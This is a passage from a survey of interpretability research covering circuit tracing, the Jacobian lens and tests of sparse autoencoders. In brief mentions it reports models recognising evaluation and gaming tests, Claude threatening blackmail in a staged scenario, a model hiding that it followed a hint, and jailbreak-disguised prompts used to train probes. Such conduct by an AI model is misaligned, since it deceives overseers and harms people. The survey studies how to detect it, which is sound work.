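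Access to the biggest models matters because some behaviour may appear only in them. The developers of vLLM-Lens cite work from 2026 that found signs that Kimi K2.5 recognised when it was being tested, and found the 750-billion-parameter GLM-5 gaming its tests. The same researchers did not find this in smaller models. If that pattern holds, a researcher limited to models of up to 70 billion parameters could run every experiment correctly and still miss behaviour that developers need to understand.

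The service is also better suited to patching a few hundred prompts, which takes little compute, than to training sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind typically used 8 billion tokens to train each of its autoencoders. Running that much text through Llama 3.1 405B takes about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations, which would occupy all eight H200s for more than three weeks at a typical 40% of their peak speed. A shared service can hardly give one user that much time, so sparse autoencoders for the largest models will still have to come from companies or from groups with their own clusters.

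More hardware would help with this, but interpretability researchers have to compete with other fields for it. NDIF is part of a national programme that gives American researchers access to AI computing. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* (2026) reports that the programme has supported more than 600 research teams since 2024, working on subjects as varied as crop pests and cancer treatment.

More hardware would not change the habits of researchers who could already run better models than the ones they study. Small models are quicker to experiment on, and GPT-2 small may still be the right choice for studying how attention heads copy a name.

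For questions that need the largest models, the hardware shortfall is modest by the standards of public science. Two of Delta's eight H200 machines could hold Kimi K2.5 at 16 bits per weight, and NDIF already has one. But the largest models keep growing. If Zhipu releases the weights of GLM-5.5, at roughly 3 trillion parameters, holding them at the same precision would take six machines.

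## Circuit tracing: methods invented in a company and rebuilt on open models

Anthropic developed two prominent interpretability methods on its closed Claude models. Circuit tracing, published in March 2025, maps the steps a model takes to answer a prompt. The Jacobian lens, published in July 2026, lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to output. Researchers soon rebuilt both methods for open-weight models, though some had Anthropic's help or worked at Google DeepMind.

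### How circuit tracing works

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to produce an attribution graph, which shows the latents that influenced each other and the output on one prompt. (Anthropic calls latents "features".) The method has six steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent can contribute to several layers, to imitate the model's MLPs.
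2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. This "replacement model" is easier to read but often behaves differently from the original. For an 18-layer test model, the largest transcoder produced the same next token half the time, on prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident.
3. Correct the replacement model for one prompt. The researchers add the transcoder's errors back in and freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling of activations at their values from the original run. The output then matches exactly.
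4. Calculate how much each active latent contributed to each later one.
5. Prune the graph. A short prompt can produce millions of connections, so an algorithm keeps those that matter most to the output. It typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes at the cost of a fifth of the behaviour explained. Researchers then group similar latents by hand.
6. Change some latents in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

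The last step is necessary because the replacement model may reach the same answer by a different route.

With attention frozen, the contributions in step 4 just add up:

contribution of s to t = a_s × w_st

score of t = the sum of all contributions to t

Here a_s is the activation of the earlier latent s, and w_st is the combined strength of the direct paths from s to t, including those through the frozen attention heads. Latent t becomes active only if its score passes its threshold. In this invented example, three latents contribute to a latent that has a threshold of 2 and makes the model say "Austin".

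| Earlier latent | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Say a capital | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Dallas | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The score is 2.7, so the latent is active. Without Texas, the score would be 1.2 and the latent would stay at zero. Dallas contributes only 0.4 directly, but its total effect may be larger if it also activates Texas.

Because the method freezes attention, the graph shows what information moved between words but not why the model moved it. For example, the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph traced the three letters back to the right words but showed hardly any influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" acts mainly by directing attention, which their method can't explain.

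### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, using a transcoder with 30 million latents. Haiku completes one of the paper's prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". The model could work out the state and then its capital, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

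The graph showed both routes. In one, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, which combined with latents for capitals to produce "Austin". The other was a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. To check the two-step route, the researchers suppressed or replaced groups of latents in Haiku itself.

| Change | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" barely changes, and Haiku names other state capitals |
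| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, and "Texas" barely changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Haiku's answer is no longer a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Haiku answers "Sacramento" |

The California latents came from a similar prompt about Oakland. Replacing Texas with a place that isn't a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention.

The changed answers are better evidence for the graph than the changes in other latents. The researchers' technique holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects on latents before that layer must agree with the graph.

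This example is one of the successes, but the graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even those graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. In another case, Haiku seemed to choose a rhyme before writing the line that ended with it, but the researchers found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

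### The circuit-tracer library and Neuronpedia

Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat these interventions, because Haiku is a closed model. On 29 May 2025, two months after the papers, Anthropic released a free library for tracing circuits in open-weight models. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it as part of the Anthropic Fellows programme, which supports outside researchers. Ameisen and Lindsey mentored them. Hanna had earlier worked on the study of circuits across Pythia's checkpoints.

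The library, *circuit-tracer*, computes a graph, displays it in a browser and lets the user test the graph by setting latents to new values. It first supported Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and later Qwen3 4B. The Gemma graphs use transcoders that Google DeepMind trained for Gemma Scope, so outsiders who run the library on Gemma use one company's method with another company's model and transcoders.

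Neuronpedia, the website for browsing latents, also lets people make graphs without installing anything. Johnny Lin leads the site at Decode Research. Users can search written explanations of the latents and use the latents to steer a model. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-27B* page hosts the latents from Gemma Scope 2. Programmers can also fetch the site's data automatically.

Neuronpedia's funding is less clear. Anthropic credited Decode Research with adding the graphs to the site but did not name its funders. That makes it hard to judge how much the site depends on the companies whose methods and latents it hosts.

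### What the replications found

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode Research, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind described the early replications in a joint report. The method's inventors helped write it, so it isn't an independent audit. But EleutherAI and Goodfire had each written their own version of the software. By the time of the report, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia.

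The Dallas result also appeared in Gemma 2 2B, a fairly weak model. Its Texas latents activated before those for outputting "Austin", and the model had a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" as well.

Hanna and a colleague, Aaron Mueller, obtained a new result with Llama 3.2 1B. They studied fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", which could continue with "he was arrested" or with "was discarded". They found latents that mark where a clause ends, and changing these latents changed how the model continued the sentence.

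Other graphs were harder to interpret. To find a rhyme for "bent", models used latents for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es", as well as latents for the rhyme itself. A model may combine several rough rules, or its transcoder may have split one rule into pieces.

The most direct test is Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. In 2023, Hanna and two colleagues had shown how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a year after 1711. Certain neurons in its MLPs lower the scores of years before the start date and raise the scores of years after it. Goodfire tested whether circuit tracing would find this mechanism without prior information about its location.

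Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 latents on 100 million tokens. Its next-token predictions matched the original model's 59% of the time. The researchers made a graph for the sentence about 1711 and selected the latents that most affected the top ten answers. They then measured how each latent changed the scores of different end years for about 100 start years.

They found latents that favoured later years, as expected, but the details differed from the 2023 circuit:

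- The most influential latent for one of the answers favoured large numbers whatever the start year. It would raise the score of 62 even for a war that began in 1790.
- One latent affected the scores only when the start year was 1711, more like an entry in a lookup table than a general rule.
- Another favoured small numbers, which is wrong for this task.
- One favoured even end years after odd start years. It was also active in phrases like "pros and cons", so it may represent contrast in general.

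The graph showed which parts of the model were relevant without the laborious experiments of 2023, but it gave a messier picture of how those parts work. Goodfire had selected the latents from a single prompt, and its researchers think combining many prompts might give a cleaner circuit.

The joint report describes a similar problem with addition. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark at MIT had found evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them by a kind of trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition instead show separate latents for different combinations of digits. Transcoders aren't trained to preserve this geometry, so they can break the helix into fragments. A graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds in general. In many graphs, the parts the transcoder can't explain are too large for anyone to trace the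 important circuits.

The replications also produced practical advice. Cross-layer transcoders beat the simpler single-layer kind on GPT-2, but not dramatically. Skip transcoders, which did well in Google DeepMind's one-prompt test, had no clear advantage over ordinary ones on 260 prompts with GPT-2, though they helped somewhat on Llama. Training without the usual shuffling of the data made little difference, so university groups can avoid the storage that shuffling requires, more than 130 terabytes for a billion tokens of Llama 1B's activations.

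In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) at Boston University investigate why an attention head attends to a particular word, which methods that freeze attention leave unexplained. They split the head's input into the contributions of earlier components, separate each contribution into the directions the head reads, and remove the most influential pieces until the head stops attending to that word. They repeat this for earlier heads to build a circuit, which takes one run of the model and doesn't require training a transcoder.

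They used it on the task about Mary and John. The circuit in GPT-2 small depended heavily on the order of the names, while the one in a small Pythia model was more sensitive to wording. A description of "the" circuit for this task may therefore combine several circuits. One weakness of the method is that it treats each MLP as a single unit. The signals between components are also harder to label in the larger Gemma 2 2B, where only 31% were interpretable by the group's test, compared with 63% in GPT-2 small.

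### The Jacobian lens

Circuit tracing requires a transcoder, plus a graph for each prompt. Anthropic's second method takes much less work and produces a list of words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) starts from the logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of a model into word scores as if they came from the last layer. The logit lens gives poor results in earlier layers, where the model may represent the same concept differently.

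The Jacobian lens corrects for the difference. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

J_ℓ = the average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the residual stream at that layer and h_final is the residual stream at the last layer. The derivative shows how a tiny change in h_ℓ would alter h_final, at the same word or any later one. The average covers different positions in 1,000 prompts. It is meant to capture what an activation generally disposes the model to say, rather than the use the model makes of it in one sentence. To read an activation, they calculate

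word scores = softmax(W_U × norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where W_U is the matrix the model itself uses to score words after the last layer, norm is its usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If J_ℓ changes nothing, the result is the ordinary logit lens.

Each word in the vocabulary then has its own direction, and the researchers call the set of activations built from a few of these directions the "J-space". They argue that it works like a global workspace, which in neuroscience means a small store of information that many parts of the brain can use.

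Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (6 July 2026) gives the example of the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens shows "spider" partway through Claude's layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency, which suggests that all four use the same representation. When they removed the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions, but it lost almost all of its multi-step reasoning.

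The lens misses concepts that take more than one token to express, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Commenters on a LessWrong copy of *A global workspace in language models* criticised the name "J-space" because it isn't a subspace in the usual mathematical sense. Combinations of the word directions may produce any activation, so the definition depends on using only a few at a time. This weakens the idea of a separate channel inside the model but doesn't affect the spider experiment.

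### How quickly others reproduced the lens

The first known reproduction was finished before the paper came out. Anthropic had sent a draft to Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and asked him for a public review. In the resulting review, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda (2026) reports that he and two participants in MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B.

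They used 25 short prompts instead of 1,000, and a coding agent did much of the work by following the paper. A quick trial on a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters took about an hour with four prompts on eight H200 processors. The National Deep Inference Fabric's largest machine has the same hardware, so public computing can support the lens for models this large, though not the training of sparse autoencoders for them.

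Nanda's team also found that some Chinese tokens in Qwen's vocabulary, which stand for whole phrases such as "what does it mean", appeared in the lens when Qwen read ambiguous text. One example was an unexpected line break that could mean the text was a poem. Suppressing these tokens seemed to make the model worse at working out the context. The result is preliminary, but Anthropic could hardly have found it with a model whose vocabulary lacks such tokens.

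Anthropic released its code with the post and worked with Neuronpedia on a demonstration using open-weight models, so others could try the lens immediately. One reader asked Qwen to copy a sentence while thinking about sea creatures in the first half and land animals in the second. The words in the lens shifted roughly as requested, but they were noisy and the reader ran no controls. *JLence* is a separate version of the method, rebuilt on a Mac by someone who believed there was no public code. It covers two Qwen2.5 models and two Gemma 2 models with up to 9 billion parameters.

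*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026), by a self-described beginner, compared how well the Jacobian lens and the logit lens recover the model's next token. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Next-token prediction is a poor test of a method designed to show what a model might say later, but the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting the following few words. These results are weak evidence against Anthropic's claims about Claude, because the logit lens is unusually good on GPT-2 and models this small may do little of the multi-step reasoning that the Jacobian lens is supposed to reveal.

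Another outsider tested whether the lens could detect hidden behaviour, in this case whether Qwen2.5 7B had followed a misleading hint in a question without saying so. According to a comment under Nanda's review, the lens scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a method that only counted words in the transcript. The difference was smaller than the margin the tester had set in advance.

The result matters because Anthropic presents the lens partly as a safety tool. In a staged scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed such words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Nanda finds the readings fairly persuasive but is less sure about the effect of suppression, since suppressing these words also changes what the model writes, which could alter its later behaviour.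 He considers the lens more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. The Qwen test supports that view, though it covers only one behaviour in one small model.

### Who sets the agenda

Anthropic has a large influence on what other researchers study. They have reused its examples as well as its methods, and even the Boston group traced the Dallas prompt. The survey by Barez and colleagues has a section on circuits built from replacement models and another on the Jacobian lens, which had appeared only four months earlier.

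The company also affects who gets to work on its methods first. Hanna and Piotrowski had its support and mentors, and Nanda had an advance draft. Nanda's reproduction doesn't count as outside research, because he works for a frontier developer. The circuit-tracer library is a borderline case. The work by the Boston group, EleutherAI and the hobbyists clearly counts, and so does Goodfire's if start-ups are included. Outsiders had more freedom with the Jacobian lens, which takes less computing power and can be fitted to a small model on a good laptop. Circuit tracing is practical mainly on models for which someone has already trained transcoders.

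However, both methods build on ideas from outside Anthropic. Ameisen and colleagues say their graphs use essentially the same core logic as a 2024 method by Jacob Dunefsky of Yale, Philippe Chlenski of Columbia and Nanda. A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced the logit lens on the forum LessWrong in 2020.

University findings have also guided what Anthropic looked for. Its graphs of 36 + 59 show one route that estimates the sum and another that works out the last digit. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues at the Technion in Israel had already described addition in language models as a "bag of heuristics" of this kind, and Ameisen and colleagues adapted their plotting method. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that Anthropic revised its workspace paper partly in response to their questions.

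Google DeepMind has borrowed from outsiders too. The skip transcoders in Gemma Scope 2 follow work by Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI.

People as well as ideas move between the two sides. A year after writing circuit-tracer with Hanna, Piotrowski co-authored Anthropic's paper on the Jacobian lens.

In these cases the companies mostly contributed scale, engineering and access to a strong model, while several of the underlying ideas came from universities, a nonprofit and a blogger. The exchange is still unequal because Anthropic can try any published method on Claude, but outsiders can use Anthropic's methods only if the company publishes them, and then only on weaker models.

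## AxBench and other university tests of sparse autoencoders

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all invested in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by late 2024, but the usual scores for reconstruction and readability didn't show whether SAEs were more useful than simpler methods. In January and February 2025, researchers at Stanford, Bristol and MIT published more direct tests, and the results were mostly bad for SAEs.

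### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues at Stanford (2025) compared SAEs with more than a dozen other ways of detecting concepts in a model or steering it. They used the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with Gemma Scope SAEs at two layers of each. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of the SAE latents, so every concept supposedly had a matching latent.

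In the detection task, a method has to classify passages by whether they contain the concept. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the passages that contain it. Some of the passages without it were made harder to classify by using a related word in a different sense. The score is the chance that the method rates a passage with the concept higher than one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

In the steering task, a method has to make Gemma bring up the concept while it follows an unrelated instruction. A language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

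score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A reply rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A zero on any of the three ratings makes the overall score zero, so a model gets no credit for only repeating the name of the concept.

One of the simplest alternatives was difference-in-means, which subtracts one average activation from another. Arditi and colleagues had used it to find the refusal direction. To detect a concept, researchers take the dot product of its direction and a new activation. Scores in the table are averages over the four layers. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights, and ReFT-r1, the group's own method, learns one direction for both tasks.

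| Method | Detection | Steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words in the passage | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Asking the model to mention the concept worked better than any change to its activations. The SAEs were far behind difference-in-means on detection but closer to it on steering. Difference-in-means won 58.7% of the steering comparisons between the two, counting ties as half a win, but both methods scored poorly on a scale that goes up to 2.

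The detection scores probably overstate how well the methods that had training examples detect concepts. Counting words did nearly as well as a probe, so much of the task may only require recognising vocabulary. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the passages with the concept, while Gemma wrote the ordinary ones without it, so a trained method could raise its score by recognising the writer's style.

### Why the simple methods did better

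The simple methods had 144 labelled examples of each concept. An SAE has to find the concept without labels, and then someone has to describe the right latent correctly. The last row of the table separates these two steps, because there Wu and colleagues ignored Neuronpedia's descriptions and chose the latent that best classified the training passages. Detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the detection gap came from bad descriptions. Steering got slightly worse, which means the best latent for detecting a concept need not be the best for producing it.

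Labelled examples are also cheap to generate. Each cost less than $0.00006, so a set of 144 cost under a cent, and sets for 16,000 concepts would cost under $140. By comparison, training Gemma Scope took computing power worth several hundred thousand dollars. But researchers can only generate examples of a concept they already have in mind.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) of the Technical University of Denmark tested whether better descriptions of latents would improve steering. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for Gemma Scope latents that were active on a large share of the words in posts with a given tag and rarely elsewhere, and kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum. When they steered Gemma 2 9B with these latents, the scores on several forums came close to LoRA's, though prompting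 still did better. Random latents with Neuronpedia's descriptions got low scores, similar to those in AxBench.

This shows that Gemma Scope contains some latents that steer well, but not that a user who wants a particular concept will find one, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches. Prompting also scored higher on their topics than on Neuronpedia's, so their topics were probably easier. Jørgensen and Hansen recommend latents more for research than for products, since steering with them is a form of "controlled damage" to the model.

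### Probes with and without sparse autoencoders

SAEs might still help when training data are scarce or unreliable. A probe on raw activations can pick up accidental patterns in a small dataset, and a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should be less prone to this. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 datasets, for tasks such as spotting front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences. They used Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope, and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with Fudan University's Llama Scope.

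To build an SAE probe, they found the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on those alone. They compared it with five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations. A fair comparison is harder than it looks, because anyone who tries many SAE probes and reports the best test score will find some that win by luck. So the researchers imitated someone choosing a tool:

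1. Train the five standard classifiers, pick the one that does best on validation data, and record its score on separate test data.
2. Add the SAE probes to the choice, pick again and record the new test score.
3. Subtract the first score from the second.

With plenty of data, the SAE probes were selected on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding them slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them also did not raise the average score with as few as two training examples, or when one class made up as little as 5% of the data. The team compared an SAE probe directly with ordinary logistic regression for mislabelled data and for test data of a different kind from the training data, and the SAE probe did worse on average.

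A probe can fail on unfamiliar data. For example, one latent scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences, but only 0.64 after the sentences were translated into French. The latent wasn't active on the French phrase.

Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting questions about dangerous biology. Its researchers had pooled latents over the whole prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last word. When the MIT group pooled latents too, SAE probes beat ordinary ones on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. That share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also used the whole prompt. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni and Engels say they repeatedly found SAEs promising until they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

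This was only partly an outside test. The two lead authors and Max Tegmark were at MIT, but Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the main senior author, and another co-author, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, had helped create Gemma Scope.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

Researchers have also tested whether an SAE would get good scores even if there were nothing to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For these copies, they either drew new weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones or used the checkpoint that EleutherAI had saved before the first training step.

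The Bristol group then sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B describe them and test the descriptions. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. The test was still informative, because the scores fell almost to chance when the researchers fed the trained model random noise in place of word representations. Small models also showed a clearer difference between trained and random weights.

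A random network can produce readable latents because text already has a sparse structure. Suppose an input x combines a few active concepts z through a matrix D. Multiplying by random weights W gives

x = Dz, so Wx = (WD)z

The output combines the same few concepts in new directions, and an SAE can still find them. But the latents in random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular words, while latents in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score for readable latents doesn't prove that an SAE has found anything the model learned, but they don't conclude that SAEs fail on trained models.

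Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made the SAE random instead of the model. They worked with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and froze either the encoder or the dictionary directions at random values. In a third version, they let the directions move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of their random starting points. These are their summary figures:

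| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that point, which leaves a lot of room to learn. The fully frozen versions don't have this problem, and they also did well on most measures.

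The researchers also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. In the more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. This setting is harsher than a real model in one respect, because it has one active feature for every five dimensions, while the group's Gemma SAEs activated one latent for every 7 to 29 dimensions. But it shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the features that produced them.

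### Google DeepMind's own negative results

In March 2025, after these three university papers came out, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its own disappointing results. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tried to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's refusals). They tested the probes on new datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks and with harmless prompts that looked harmful.

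An ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999 on the new data. The best single latent couldn't fit the training data. A probe with about 20 latents fit the training data but did distinctly worse on the new data, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Probes trained on the SAEs' reconstructions also did worse on the new data than probes trained on the original activations, so the SAEs were discarding information the task needed.

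The team announced that it was making basic SAE research a lower priority "as a result of this and parallel work". It called its own probing results disheartening but not enough on their own to justify the change. It also cited the MIT study, AxBench and a 2024 study by Eoin Farrell and colleagues in which SAEs did worse than other methods at making a model forget hazardous knowledge. It mentioned known faults in SAEs and the shortage of convincing successes as well.

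University research contributed to the decision, by the company's own account. But Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote the MIT paper, and their colleague Arthur Conmy co-wrote the one on forgetting. Of the three studies, only AxBench had no author from the DeepMind team, and its authors thank Nanda for advice on choosing latents.

Smith and colleagues thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, but still expected them to be useful in some situations, especially for investigating puzzling behaviour.

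### Whether these were the right tests

Samuel Marks, who had led the study that repaired a biased classifier with SAEs, objected that probing doesn't test SAEs themselves, because even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that work better on unfamiliar data. He thought the experiments instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. In his view, a fairer test would let a person read the latents and remove the irrelevant ones, as he and his colleagues had done with those for gender.

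A DeepMind author replied that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, and that a large performance gap between SAEs and ordinary probes suggests the SAEs missed the right concept. Marks conceded that some of the earlier successes now looked less impressive. For example, simply deleting gendered words from the biographies works well on the professor and nurse task.

*Position* (2025) defends SAEs by distinguishing acting on known concepts from discovering unknown ones. Someone who wants to detect harmful requests can collect examples and train a probe, but someone trying to find out why a hospital's model makes strange predictions may not know which concept to collect examples of. On this argument, SAEs should be judged on discovery, whereas AxBench and the probing studies tested them on known concepts.

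The negative studies offer some support for SAEs. Smith and colleagues found a latent for question marks that separated their harmless prompts from their harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data before training any probes, so SAEs contributed to the ordinary probe's near-perfect score. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that was active on full stops and distinguished AI text from human text, because the AI passages in that dataset more often ended with a full stop.

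However, the MIT group later found the same flaw without SAEs, by running an ordinary classifier over millions of words and looking at where it responded most strongly. This method takes more work and may miss a flaw that is only the second or third most important pattern. The main arguments for SAEs as a discovery tool are therefore convenience and breadth, but none of these studies measured how much time they save.

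### Whether better dictionaries would help

Another reply is that the tests used immature SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found no statistically significant improvement in probing. But researchers can hardly improve SAEs without a way to tell which are better.

Adam Karvonen and Can Rager led *SAEBench* (2025), an attempt to provide a common standard, and Marks and Nanda supervised it. It goes beyond reconstruction by testing whether a few latents can classify text, whether a language model can describe latents accurately, and whether removing latents gets rid of an unwanted association. It later added the 113 datasets from the MIT study.

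David Chanin, who had worked on SAEBench, examined its reliability in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). Chanin first ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. Scores on the MIT datasets were typically around 0.8, and two SAEs had to differ by only 0.008 for the difference to be reliable. In one setting of a test called targeted probe perturbation, the average score was 0.094, and two SAEs had to differ by 0.083.

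Chanin then trained new SAEs and tested them repeatedly during training. At some settings, two of the tests gave lower scores the longer an SAE had trained, as if training made it worse. Chanin recommends dropping these two tests, which are based on the method that Marks and colleagues used to repair the biased classifier. The result suggests that a method can work convincingly in a single demonstration and still be hard to turn into a general measurement.

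Only 7 of 34 measures showed differences between four variants of one SAE design that were clearly larger than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other measures, a different variant scored best in each of three training runs. Small published improvements in SAEs may therefore be noise, and real improvements may have gone unnoticed. Reconstruction error distinguishes SAEs most clearly, but the experiments with artificial features show that a low error guarantees little about an SAE's quality.

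### A shared test for circuits and variables

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for interpretability methods in general. None of its 23 authors listed a frontier developer as an affiliation. Its four tasks are the sentence about Mary and John, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The researchers used GPT-2 small and small open-weight models from Alibaba, Google and Meta, plus a model they trained to contain a known circuit.

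One half of the benchmark scores methods for finding circuits. Researchers disable everything outside a proposed circuit and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the difference between the logits of two answers, and "nothing" means that every component is disabled. If m is 3.5 for the full model, 0.5 with everything disabled and 2.9 for the circuit, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.8. Mueller and colleagues calculate this for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, so a method's score doesn't depend on one favorable circuit size.

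They then summarise the results with two scores. One rewards high faithfulness, and the other penalises any deviation from a faithfulness of 1. The difference matters for GPT-2 small, which has heads that make the wrong name more likely. A circuit without those heads may outperform the whole model, which is good if the aim is to find the components that help, but bad if the aim is to describe what the model does.

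The other half scores methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable, such as the carried digit in an addition. The best method was distributed alignment search, which uses labelled examples to learn which directions to swap between two runs. SAE latents did no better than neurons, which SAEs are supposed to improve on. This is arguably a worse result for SAEs than AxBench's, though the variables were again known in advance.

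Anyone can submit a method to MIB's public leaderboards, which score it on data the entrant hasn't seen. This makes it harder for researchers to tune a method to the test or to compare it only with weak alternatives.

### What outsiders could not have tested on Claude

The Stanford group could run AxBench's comparison only because Gemma's weights, Google's dictionaries and Neuronpedia's descriptions were all public. The random-network test required even more access, since Heap and colleagues had to replace every weight in some of the models, which no company offers through an interface. Outsiders can't test Anthropic's findings about Claude in these ways.

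Anthropic's result on dangerous biology is the clearest example. Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that it came from comparison with weak alternative methods or from an unusual dataset, and they showed on their own data how each could produce misleading results. They couldn't check which explanation was right because they didn't have Anthropic's dataset.

Publicly released SAEs also helped researchers who defend the method. Jørgensen and Hansen could respond to AxBench using the same family of SAEs and the same scoring method, and most of their experiments ran within a day on one machine with H100 processors. Korznikov and colleagues trained their own SAEs, each of which took about 12 hours on a single A100.

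All these tests used models with at most 9 billion parameters. SAEs might work better on much larger models, which may represent abstract concepts more cleanly, or the SAEs might miss even more.

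## What the companies now study, and what outsiders cannot reach

University tests of sparse autoencoders helped persuade Google DeepMind's interpretability team to do less basic research on them in 2025. The team had wanted to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but by the end of that year it had shifted more effort to problems it expected to matter for safety soon. Anthropic's team, which had shared the original aim, announced a similar change a year later.

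If companies are leaving basic science to universities, the outside share of that work should rise. But the most useful safety research may now require access to closed models, training records and data on real incidents. In that case, outsiders could write most of the papers and still be unable to study the most important questions.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

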